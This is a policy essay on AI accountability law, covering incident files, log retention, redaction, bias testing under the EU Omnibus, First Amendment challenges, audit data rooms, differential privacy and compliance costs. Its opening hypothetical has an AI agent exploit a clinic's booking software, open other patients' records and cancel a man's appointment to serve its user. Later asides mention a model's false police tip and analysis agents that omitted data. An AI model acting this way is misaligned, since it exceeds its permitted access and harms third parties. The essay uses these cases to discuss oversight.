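Suppose a woman tells an AI agent that she has depression and asks it to book the earliest appointment at a clinic. The clinic has no free slots, so the agent exploits a weakness in the booking software, opens other patients' records and cancels a man's appointment to make room for her. The developer then prepares a file for the regulator.

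| Part of the file | Privacy | Trade secrets | Public security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | The woman's name and illness | Little | Little here, but a great deal if a user had asked about weapons |
| System logs | Other patients' names and appointments | How the company's software plans and carries out tasks | The exact steps that got the agent into the booking software |
| Model details | Usually nothing | Training methods, hidden instructions, the design of filters | Which safeguards failed and how to get past them |

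The regulator probably doesn't need the woman's name, so the developer can replace it with a code. It does need the steps the agent took. Publishing those steps is dangerous until someone fixes the booking software, but after that there is much less reason to keep them secret. Trade secrets also lose value as companies replace their models, whereas the woman's illness may stay sensitive for the rest of her life. A law that applies the same secrecy rules to the whole file will either expose her or hide the technical lessons for too long.

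A company can also use one interest, such as privacy, as an excuse to protect another. Privacy justifies removing the woman's name, but not a line showing that the company's monitors raised an alarm that nobody looked at.

### How long should companies keep logs?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need, a principle called data minimisation, and to delete it when they no longer need it. Investigators would rather keep everything, because nobody knows in advance which log will matter. For example, if Anthropic had deleted its logs after 30 days, the evidence of its model's false tip to the police would have been gone before anyone noticed it.

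The AI Act requires companies to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months, unless data protection law requires otherwise. But keeping everything would create a large store of data that thieves could target. A chatbot service with 10 million conversations a day would hold about 1.8 billion after six months, and very few would ever matter to an investigation.

A better approach is to keep some logs longer than others. Companies could keep records of what agents did, such as the commands they ran and the sites they visited, for longer than the text of customers' conversations. If a monitor raised an alarm, the company would preserve the related conversations too. Logs from internal tests usually contain little customer data, so companies could keep them for years.

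Hoefer notes that the US federal guidance of October calls for tamper-resistant logs. These are good evidence, but it is hard to delete one person's data from a log that nobody can alter. Companies can instead put only a code in the log and store the person's details separately, so that they can be deleted. This works less well for chat logs, because people type their own names, employers and illnesses into the conversation.

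### Why a bias test may need sensitive data

To find out whether a hiring program rejects disabled applicants more often, testers have to know which applicants are disabled. They sometimes guess such traits instead, for example ethnicity from names and postcodes, but wrong guesses make a biased tool look fairer than it is.

Suppose a tool selects 50% of group A and 35% of group B, and the groups are the same size. The true impact ratio is 0.70, below the 0.8 that US regulators treat as a warning sign. If the tester guesses each person's group correctly 80% of the time, the measured rates will be:

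Group A: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 35% = 47%

Group B: 0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 50% = 38%

Measured impact ratio = 38 ÷ 47 = 0.81

The tool now appears to pass, although it treats applicants exactly as before.

The GDPR generally bans the use of "special categories" of personal data, including ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. A person's sex is not on the list, so ordinary data protection rules cover it. The original AI Act made an exception for bias testing, but only for developers of high-risk systems. The 2026 Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, replaced this with Article 4a, which extends the exception to deployers of high-risk systems and to developers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The Omnibus's recitals explain that deployers can cause bias too, and that tools outside the high-risk category,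 such as some that assess permit applications, can also discriminate.

The data must be strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. The organisation must also meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including replacing names with codes.
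3. Only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data, and the organisation documents their access.
4. No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

Article 4a is already in force, so developers can test their systems for bias before the high-risk rules begin in December 2027. Orrick points out that the extension does not require anyone to look for bias.

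According to Mondaq, the EU's data protection authorities supported the aim of the Commission's proposed change but warned that it must not lower the protection of fundamental rights. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, says the final law "weakens or complicates" safeguards on sensitive data. The exception does let many more organisations handle such data, and each one decides for itself whether it needs to. But the conditions are strict, and regulators can check the organisations' written reasons.

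The conditions may cause more trouble for auditors. Read literally, the fourth could stop a company from giving the data to an outside auditor. The fifth means an auditor who arrives a year later may be unable to repeat the test. Companies can partly solve this by keeping the test code and the totals for each group, and by having auditors run their tests while the data still exists.

### Who sees the full version?

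Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities and notified bodies to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests. They may request only strictly necessary data, and must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it. This lets a company hand over a full document without publishing it.

California's SB 53 treats published documents and incident reports differently. Developers can redact what they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted text for five years. Incident reports go to the state in full but are exempt from the public records law. The Legislature justified this exemption by finding that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

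| Document | What the public sees | What the government sees |
|---|---|---|
| Information that EU authorities obtain under the AI Act | What the authorities choose or have to release | Everything they obtain |
| California safety frameworks and transparency reports | Redacted version | The same version, unless an investigation or lawsuit produces more |
| California incident reports | Yearly anonymised summary | Full report |
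| Illinois audit reports | Redacted version | A copy, possibly also redacted |
| Audits of large online platforms in the EU | Redacted version | Full report |

Journalists can still ask the European Commission for documents under the EU's general access law. The Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. SB 53's exemption does not require this balancing.

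### Does redaction defeat accountability?

Readers couldn't properly check METR's November assessment of Anthropic because the company had redacted most of the strongest evidence. A company that chooses its own redactions can also remove an embarrassing fact and call it a trade secret.

Without redaction, companies would put less in writing, and some reports would help attackers. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing summarised or redacted audit reports while giving full versions to company boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. Accountability depends on whether someone independent can read the full version and act on it. The EU's platform audits meet this test because the Commission can compare the two versions. California's safety frameworks don't, because SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted text but doesn't require them to send it to the state.

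California could check developers' redactions at little cost by letting officials demand the full text of a few each year, chosen at random. Developers wouldn't know which ones officials would pick, so they would have to be able to justify them all. The state could also ban developers from redacting an auditor's overall conclusion, and make security redactions expire once the developer has fixed the fault.

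Incident reports are harder, because governments want to use them both to learn from failures and to punish those responsible. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* reviewed nine safety-critical industries and found that a single system rarely does both, since the two goals often require opposite designs. It suggests that governments may need separate systems. A confidential one could collect candid reports of near misses and share the lessons without naming companies, and another could handle possible violations.

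### When the government gets hacked

Full reports help regulators, but a collection of them would also be useful to spies. In January 2024, hackers broke into a tool that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, used to collect security information from chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that they had taken data, but warned that they might have had access to the plants' vulnerability assessments and security plans. In 2016, hackers stole unpublished company results from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system, and traders used them to make more than $4 million.

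A store of AI incident reports could contain similar material on every leading developer. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to protect reports about internal use and to limit access to staff who need them. It doesn't set the same requirement for other incident reports, which can describe equally dangerous weaknesses. A reporting safe harbour wouldn't reduce the risk of theft, because it only limits what regulators can do with a report.

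The best protection is for the government to hold less data. A regulator could take a short report and inspect the detailed logs at the company. To make later tampering detectable, the company would run the log file through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters, and send the string to the regulator. Nobody can rebuild the log from the string, but changing even one character of the log would produce a different string. The regulator would still have to trust that the log was complete and accurate when the company hashed it.

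### Can a US company refuse to publish?

In the United States, a law that forces a company to publish something can violate the First Amendment, which protects the right not to speak as well as the right to speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards that courts use:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the default. The government must have a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, and it usually loses.
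- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary.
- ***Zauderer* review**, named after a 1985 Supreme Court case, covers purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about products and services. Most disclosure laws survive it.

The outcome of a case often depends on which standard the court applies, and recent rulings have made the court's choice harder to predict. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has decided several cases that matter for AI.

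| What the law makes companies disclose | Result in the Ninth Circuit |
|---|---|
| Warnings about radiation from mobile phones | Upheld in 2019 |
| Social media companies' handling of topics such as hate speech and misinformation | Blocked in 2024 |
| Online services' risks to children and what they do about them | Blocked |
| A company's own greenhouse gas emissions and those from energy it buys | Allowed in November 2026 |
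| Emissions by suppliers and customers | Probably unconstitutional, November 2026 |
| Financial risks from climate change | Probably unconstitutional, November 2026 |
| Summaries of AI training data | Not yet decided |

The last case concerns AB 2013, a California law that has required developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data since January 2026. Elon Musk's xAI sued, claiming that the law takes its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment and compels speech in violation of the First (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). In March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people compare models, and applied intermediate scrutiny. But he warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning its free-speech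 claim later.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November, and the judges seemed sceptical of the company's arguments, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). The court had published no decision by 28 November, so developers must still comply (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, supports transparency in the case. It argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that a few large companies control what the public can learn about AI systems, and that disclosure helps people make informed decisions.

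The climate ruling of 9 November could matter more for SB 53. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) explains that the court allowed companies' own emissions figures because they are facts relevant to investors, but objected to the climate-risk reports because they require predictive and subjective judgements. The 2–1 decision is preliminary and could be appealed further.

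SB 53 requires developers to disclose facts about a product, such as a model's release date and intended uses. It also requires a summary of whether the model could contribute to 50 deaths, which looks more like a climate-risk forecast. California could reply that developers only have to summarise assessments made under their own frameworks, and that the 2024 social media ruling suggested states could require companies to publish existing policies. But SB 53 requires large developers to have a framework in the first place, which weakens this reply.

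Reports that go only to officials are probably easier to defend in court, because they don't make a company address the public. If courts strike down the published risk summaries, states may move towards confidential filing. Regulators would lose little information, but outside researchers would lose much of what they now use to compare developers. The Ninth Circuit's rulings don't bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, so the same disclosure requirement could be legal in one state and blocked in another.

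### Letting auditors look without taking copies

Companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies to borrow some of these methods, such as letting a few members of an audit team read certain material on site under a restrictive nondisclosure agreement. A supervised data room could work like this:

1. The auditor and the company agree on which documents the auditor needs.
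2. The company puts full copies on computers with no internet connection.
3. Named auditors read them there and take notes, but can't copy files.
4. Company staff check the notes for secrets before the auditors leave.
5. The auditors publish their conclusions without the protected details.

The auditors still have to trust that the company has provided every relevant document. They can test this by asking for the company's document index and choosing some items themselves. Having company staff check the auditors' notes for secrets is also risky, because the staff could remove criticism too. A regulator should settle any disputes.

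A data room suits documents, but nobody can read millions of logs in one. Auditors can instead write a program that tests the data on the company's own computers. The company first checks that the program won't copy out anything private, and the auditors receive only the agreed results. For a hiring tool, the program could match each decision to the applicant's ethnicity and return one selection rate per group, so the auditors would never see an individual record. This might also satisfy Article 4a's ban on access by other parties, though regulators haven't settled the point.

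Here the auditor has to trust that the program ran on the real data. To check, the auditor could send 50 invented applications through the employer's public website and see whether all 50 appear in the logs. If only 40 do, the logs are incomplete. The check can't rule out that the company recognised the invented applications and treated them differently.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share. The auditor would then have to trust the summary, and METR's experience with analysis agents that left out data is a reason to be careful.

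### Adding noise to statistics

Even totals can reveal something about individuals. If a regulator reports two AI incidents at a small clinic, and a reader already knows about one, the reader has learned that there was another. Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding a random number to each total before publication:

Published count = true count + random noise

The most common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which makes small errors much more likely than large ones. With noise of scale 1, the chance that the published count is off by more than t is e⁻ᵗ, which is about 37% for t = 1 and 5% for t = 3.

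| True count | Range that contains the published count 95% of the time | Largest error in that range |
|---|---|---|
| 120 incidents | 117 to 123 | 2.5% |
| 2 incidents | −1 to 5 | 150% |

The noise barely changes the count of 120, so a reader can still see whether incidents doubled in a year, but it can turn the count of 2 into 0 or 4. The method protects people because adding or removing one incident changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. A reader who sees "3" therefore can't be sure whether the true count was 2, 3 or 4.

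The regulator must not keep publishing the same count with new noise, because readers could average the results and recover the true figure. Readers also have to trust that the regulator started with the right count and added the noise honestly. Adding noise doesn't correct for incidents that companies never reported.

Noise of scale 1 can hide a single incident but not a company with many incidents. If one developer accounts for 20 of the 120 incidents, the regulator would need noise of scale 20 to hide whether that developer was in the data. The published figure could then easily be anywhere from 60 to 180. Differential privacy therefore suits large totals, such as the number of chatbot users who show signs of a mental health crisis. It is a poor fit for California's yearly summary of critical safety incidents, because that will cover a handful of developers and perhaps only a few events.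 The state would do better to describe in words what went wrong without naming the companies, though readers may still guess which ones were involved.

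## What do these duties cost, and do they weaken competitiveness?

Supervised data rooms and second audit teams make verification safer and more reliable, but they cost money. The duties also burden companies in less visible ways, by delaying releases and letting competitors learn from them for free.

| Cost | What causes it | Likely size for a large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | Writing frameworks and reports, answering regulators | Hundreds to thousands of hours a year |
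| Audit fees | Illinois's yearly audits from 2028; outside evaluations under the EU Code | $300,000 to several million dollars a year, if Brundage and colleagues' estimates are right |
| Delay before release | Tests or approvals that must finish first | Possibly tens of millions of dollars a month |
| Disclosure to rivals | Published frameworks and model reports | Unknown |
| Legal exposure | Fines, and lawsuits that use the company's own documents | Fines from $1 million per violation in California to 3% of worldwide turnover in the EU |

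Delay could easily cost more than everything else. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $1 billion a year and a government test holds it back for 30 days:

$1 billion × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ $82 million

A company might later recover some of the money it loses when a release is delayed, but it could also lose customers to a rival that released first. The California, New York and Illinois laws mostly avoid this cost because they don't require approval before release, unlike a licensing system such as the one in the proposed MONITOR Act.

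Disclosure to rivals is probably a smaller problem. A competitor that reads a developer's model report learns which tests the developer considers important and roughly how the model did on them. But several leading developers published such reports before any law required it, so they can't have thought sharing this information would hurt them much.

### What do the published estimates say?

In 2021 the European Commission estimated that the AI Act's requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of supplying an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Checking compliance would add another €3,000 to €7,500, and a deployer would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

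The same year, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy technology regulation, estimated a far higher total cost to the European economy of €31 billion over five years. It said a business with €10 million in turnover could pay up to €400,000 to deploy one high-risk system. Much of the difference comes from the quality management system, the internal procedures a developer needs to show that it complies. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's supporting study estimated that creating one from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, but replied that many companies already have one. They also said the think tank had applied the cost of high-risk AI to all AI, although they expected only 5% to 15% of systems to be high-risk.

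The researchers made the stronger case about the total. But a start-up with no existing procedures could still face a bill close to the think tank's figure, so it can't rely on the Commission's average. Both estimates came out before legislators added the rules for general-purpose models, so neither covers frontier developers.

The best official estimate of the burden of frontier reporting comes from a US rule that never took effect. When the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in 2024, it expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that would be about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's time.

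Estimates for the state laws are scarcer and less reliable. In 2025, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute asked several AI chatbots how long it would take to comply with an early version of New York's RAISE Act. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. At $150 an hour, the highest figure comes to about $420,000. Chatbots are a doubtful source, but the range is at least plausible for a law that mostly requires documents. The *2025 AI Landscape One Pager* (2025) from CCIA, a technology trade group, warns that the compliance burdens of California's SB 53 may slow AI development, but does not estimate their size.

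California's privacy agency estimated that its first draft of broader rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits would cost about 52,000 businesses $3.5 billion in the first year, or some $67,000 each. The agency then narrowed the rules, which cut the estimate to about $1.2 billion. The total cost can therefore depend more on which businesses legislators cover than on what they require.

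### Why small companies need different rules

Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on an audit and another $1 million on five full-time compliance staff. The bill is the same whatever the company earns:

$2 million ÷ $500 million = 0.4% of revenue

$2 million ÷ $5 million = 40% of revenue

The larger company would hardly notice the cost, but the smaller one would probably have to drop the product or sell itself to a bigger company. Real costs are lower for small companies because they have fewer models and less paperwork to examine, but they aren't a hundred times lower. For example, a biological-weapons test takes about as long for a small company's model as for a large company's.

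Start-up groups often make this argument. Engine's *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* quotes the governor of Virginia, who vetoed a bill on high-risk AI in 2025 because of the burden on "smaller firms and startups that lack large legal compliance departments." In comments published by S&P Global, an app developers' association warned of 50 different compliance regimes but conceded that the full economic impact "remains uncertain". Engine's policy experts said in the same publication that New York's RAISE Act would make it harder for start-ups to build AI products.

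That last claim is hard to accept for the law New York eventually passed. A start-up that builds an app on somebody else's model has no duties under it, and very few start-ups can afford to train a model above the compute threshold. The claim is more plausible for measures like Virginia's bill or the EU's high-risk rules, which apply because of what a company's software does, regardless of the company's size.

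### Lessons from data protection and financial audits

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018. In a working paper that year, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after that date. They found that EU technology companies got about 18% fewer deals each week than if they had followed the American trend, and that the average deal was about 40% smaller.

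These effects are large, but part of the gap may come from a boom in the United States rather than a loss in Europe, because American venture funding reached a record in 2018. The study also covered only the first months of the law, when investors knew least about how regulators would enforce it.

The main evidence on financial audits concerns Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It requires managers of US public companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, and an outside auditor to check the assessment. Companies with less than $75 million in shares held by outside investors had more time to comply, and Congress permanently exempted them from the auditor's check in 2010.

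Peter Iliev (2010) used the delay as a natural experiment by comparing companies just above and just below the $75 million line. Compliance made companies' reported earnings more cautious, as intended, but raised their costs and on balance reduced the market value of small firms. The Government Accountability Office later found that the median company's audit fees rose by $219,000, or 13%, in the first year without its exemption.

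By contrast, Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay (2017) estimated that the exemption saved companies $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014, but that weak controls cost some of them about $719 million in lost earnings because no auditor had made them find or fix the problems. The failure to find these weaknesses also delayed a $935 million fall in share values, so some investors bought shares at inflated prices. The main uncertainty is how many companies had hidden weaknesses, which the researchers had to estimate because nobody had audited the controls.

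Neither body of research settles the question for AI. The GDPR covers almost every business that handles personal data and limits what they can do with it, whereas the American frontier laws cover a handful of developers and mainly require them to report. The EU's high-risk rules resemble the GDPR more closely, so the investment findings are a reason for concern about those rules. Section 404 auditors could check transactions against settled accounting rules, but AI auditors have few settled rules to use, so their early audits could cost more and find less.

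Thresholds also have side effects. Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman (2009) found that some companies deliberately stayed under the $75 million line, partly by investing less. An AI developer is unlikely to hold its revenue below $500 million to avoid a $2 million bill, but it might well train a model slightly below a compute threshold, because it would give up little by doing so.

### The competitiveness argument

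Critics of state AI laws mainly claim that the laws conflict, that they slow releases, and that both problems help China. Not all of them object to the duties themselves. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, compares the California, New York and Illinois laws. It calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The libertarian Cato Institute praises the outside audits in the White House Accord, mainly because companies can choose auditors whom no government has licensed.

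Cato does want a single set of rules. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) argues that a federal law must replace state laws because experience with other digital technologies has shown a patchwork to be "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". According to Broadband Breakfast, the chief economist of CCIA, an industry group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that replacing state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

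About $561 billion of that figure, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI, not what companies spend on compliance. That estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The 131 laws also cover subjects as varied as deepfakes and chatbots for children, and only a few concern frontier models.

The frontier laws conflict much less than the total suggests. IAPP's *The New Frontier*, an analysis for privacy professionals, says New York's amendment brought its law "neatly into alignment" with California's. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) also stresses how similar the two laws are. A developer can usually satisfy all three states by following the strictest law, for example by reporting every critical safety incident within 72 hours.

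CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave a better example of a real conflict at a Washington panel on 1 December. He pointed to laws that require online services to verify users' ages while limiting the personal data they can collect to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A company can't resolve that conflict by following the stricter rule. But the conflict comes from child-safety and privacy laws, so replacing state rules on frontier audits wouldn't fix it.

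The argument that these duties slow releases is stronger for audits than for reports. The International Center for Law & Economics' *State Approaches to AI Regulation Are a Patchwork* warned that an earlier version of the RAISE Act could delay even rich developers because of a shortage of auditors and long waits. Illinois avoids most of this problem because it requires a yearly audit that doesn't have to be finished before a release. The continuous verification proposed in California could cause the delays the Center describes.

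The Trump administration has made winning the AI race with China a central aim and treats heavy regulation as an obstacle, CSIS explains. Chinese open models trailed the leading closed ones by only months in the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, so a rule that delayed American developers by several months could matter, but a few hundred hours of reporting would not. Chinese developers also face delays, because they must register public chatbots before launch.

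The effect on competitiveness also depends on what a rule delays. Holding back a finished model for a month reduces the developer's sales, but its researchers can keep working on the next one. The argument about China deserves the most weight against a cap on computing power for AI research, which would slow the research itself. Anthropic's voluntary six-week delay suggests that at least one leading developer thinks it can tolerate some delay.

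### Do the largest companies benefit?

Large companies can gain from expensive rules if their smaller competitors can't afford them. A September paper by the Center for Democracy and Technology warns of "regulatory moats" around the leading companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The GDPR offers some evidence. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers a week after the law took effect. The websites mostly dropped small suppliers, which left Google with a larger market share. The number of suppliers they used recovered by the end of 2018.

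The leading AI companies now support some of the duties they would face, which makes people suspicious. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, but in August 2026 it called SB 53 an "important foundation for frontier AI safety", as Engadget reports. It also backs the FRONTIER Act, which would place external evaluators inside frontier developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed mandatory testing and auditing.

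Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece on a conservative site, argues that Amodei's rules would favour Anthropic because the likely auditors have financial and personal ties to the company and its founders. Such ties are a good reason for conflict-of-interest rules and for letting the regulator choose the auditor, but they don't show that the audits would be lenient. METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic despite having close access to it.

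The present laws don't seem to do much to protect incumbents from competition, because the thresholds put nearly all the cost on them and almost none on their smaller rivals. Regulation could still protect incumbents in other ways. If the few qualified auditors already work with the leading developers, a new company that crosses the threshold will have to wait for an audit. If releasing a model required a licence, that wait would delay the release, which would be far more damaging than a late report. Large companies also have more influence over the rules. Cato points out that smaller developers were not included when six large companies agreed the White House Accord, although its terms may become the standard that courts apply to everyone.

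### Can verification pay for itself?

Outside checks can also help the companies that undergo them. A hospital that can't test a model itself may be more willing to buy one that a credible auditor has examined. Cato notes that audits could help courts distinguish recklessness from an accident, which should reassure careful developers. CSIS argues that federal rules based on the state laws could increase foreign trust in American technology.

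Insurers may care most about these duties. In late 2025 several US insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some business policies because they couldn't predict the losses. Audits and incident reports would give insurers data for setting prices, much as crash records do for cars, and some start-ups already sell AI insurance together with an audit. Insurance also makes an AI product easier to sell to a bank or a hospital.

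So far, this is more a reasonable expectation than a finding. Nobody has shown that audited AI developers sell more or pay less for insurance, and a weak audit could create undeserved trust in the product. The Section 404 research does suggest that verification can save companies money by making them fix problems they would otherwise ignore.

Companies should also compare these duties with the alternative, which may be improvised government action. A developer can budget for a yearly audit much more easily than for an unexpected ban. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that the June restrictions on Anthropic's models and a government request that OpenAI temporarily withhold GPT-5.6 together amounted to licensing without a law. Cato, which usually wants much less regulation, has a similar worry about the Accord, which doesn't specify what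 the government can do to a company that falls short or whether a good audit offers any protection.

### How governments can lower the cost

Size thresholds are the most effective remedy, and the FRONTIER Act would refine them. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, any developer that trains a model above 10²⁶ operations would have to provide transparency and incident reports. Developers would also need audits and a published framework once they had at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. These additional requirements would cover a well-funded laboratory long before its revenue reached the states' $500 million threshold, but would not cover one without revenue. The EU also adjusts penalties to size. The maximum fine is the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover for small and medium-sized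 companies, and the higher of the two for larger ones.

Governments can also accept each other's paperwork. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes how California, New York and Illinois would do this with federal rules:

1. A state agency decides that a federal standard is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own.
2. The developer declares that it will follow the federal standard instead.
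3. Compliance with the federal standard then counts as compliance with state law, and a breach of it counts as a breach of state law.

California and New York allow this only for incident reports, while Illinois also allows it for safety frameworks and audits. The clauses don't cover overlaps between states, so a developer can't use them to meet California's requirement with its New York report. Adding other states and the EU to the list of acceptable standards would be an easy improvement.

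Accepting another country's audits is harder, because each regulator has to trust the other's auditors. The EU AI Act lets organisations outside the EU certify high-risk systems if their country has signed an agreement with the EU. Such an agreement would do little for frontier models until both sides had standards to compare.

Common templates would save time without requiring that trust. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, proposed a common framework for AI incident reports in 2025. If regulators used the same basic form, a developer could describe an incident once and add a page for each regulator's own questions. Regulators would still define a reportable incident differently, and deciding whether an event qualifies may take longer than filling in the form.

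### Will federal law replace state law?

The most drastic remedy is pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. A federal ceiling would stop states from requiring more. A federal floor would give companies less of the uniformity they want, because states could still add their own requirements.

Congress has rejected the broadest version, a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill in July 2025, and *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) counts two failed attempts in all. In a December 2025 order, President Trump set up the litigation task force and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's original AI Act as overridden where it conflicts with federal regulation. The privacy group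 EPIC says the agency has no authority to do this (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

This pressure has worked in some states. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* credits the order with narrowing or reversing legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but not in California, New York or Illinois. In Utah, the White House called Republican Doug Fiefia's frontier AI bill "unfixable" in a letter to the state Senate, where the bill then died (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Fiefia plans to bring it back.

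Congress is now debating the FRONTIER Act and how much state law it should override. The federal drafts borrow heavily from state laws. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, "closely" tracked the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That draft also included a three-year freeze on state AI laws, which 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed in a letter. Fiefia, who signed the letter, objected at the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

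He has a point, because Congress changes its laws slowly. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants any federal law to let an agency update which developers are covered and what they must report, since Congress could otherwise lock in rules that soon go out of date. A federal ceiling on frontier duties would be reasonable if it included audits and let an agency make these updates. Without them, the country would have a single set of rules but lose Illinois's audits, and companies would save little because the state laws are already so similar.

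The November elections make a ceiling less likely. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will control both houses from January, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. But most Senate bills need 60 votes, and President Trump can veto what passes. Democrats also won full control of six more state governments, so companies may face more state AI laws before Congress agrees on a federal one.

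### EU simplification

The AI Act already applies in every EU member country, so the EU has no equivalent fight over pre-emption. Companies there complain instead about overlapping EU laws and missing technical standards. The Omnibus that took effect in July postponed the high-risk rules and extended some relief for small companies, such as simpler technical documentation, to firms with up to about 750 employees. It left most of the duties in place, so much of the saving is temporary.

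A separate Commission proposal from November 2025 would let companies report cybersecurity and data incidents through one EU portal instead of to several authorities. The Commission estimated that its wider package of digital reforms could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Like CCIA's figure, this forecast comes from an organisation arguing for its own plan. The portal is still a good idea, and it would be more useful to AI developers if it also accepted the serious-incident reports they must file under the AI Act.
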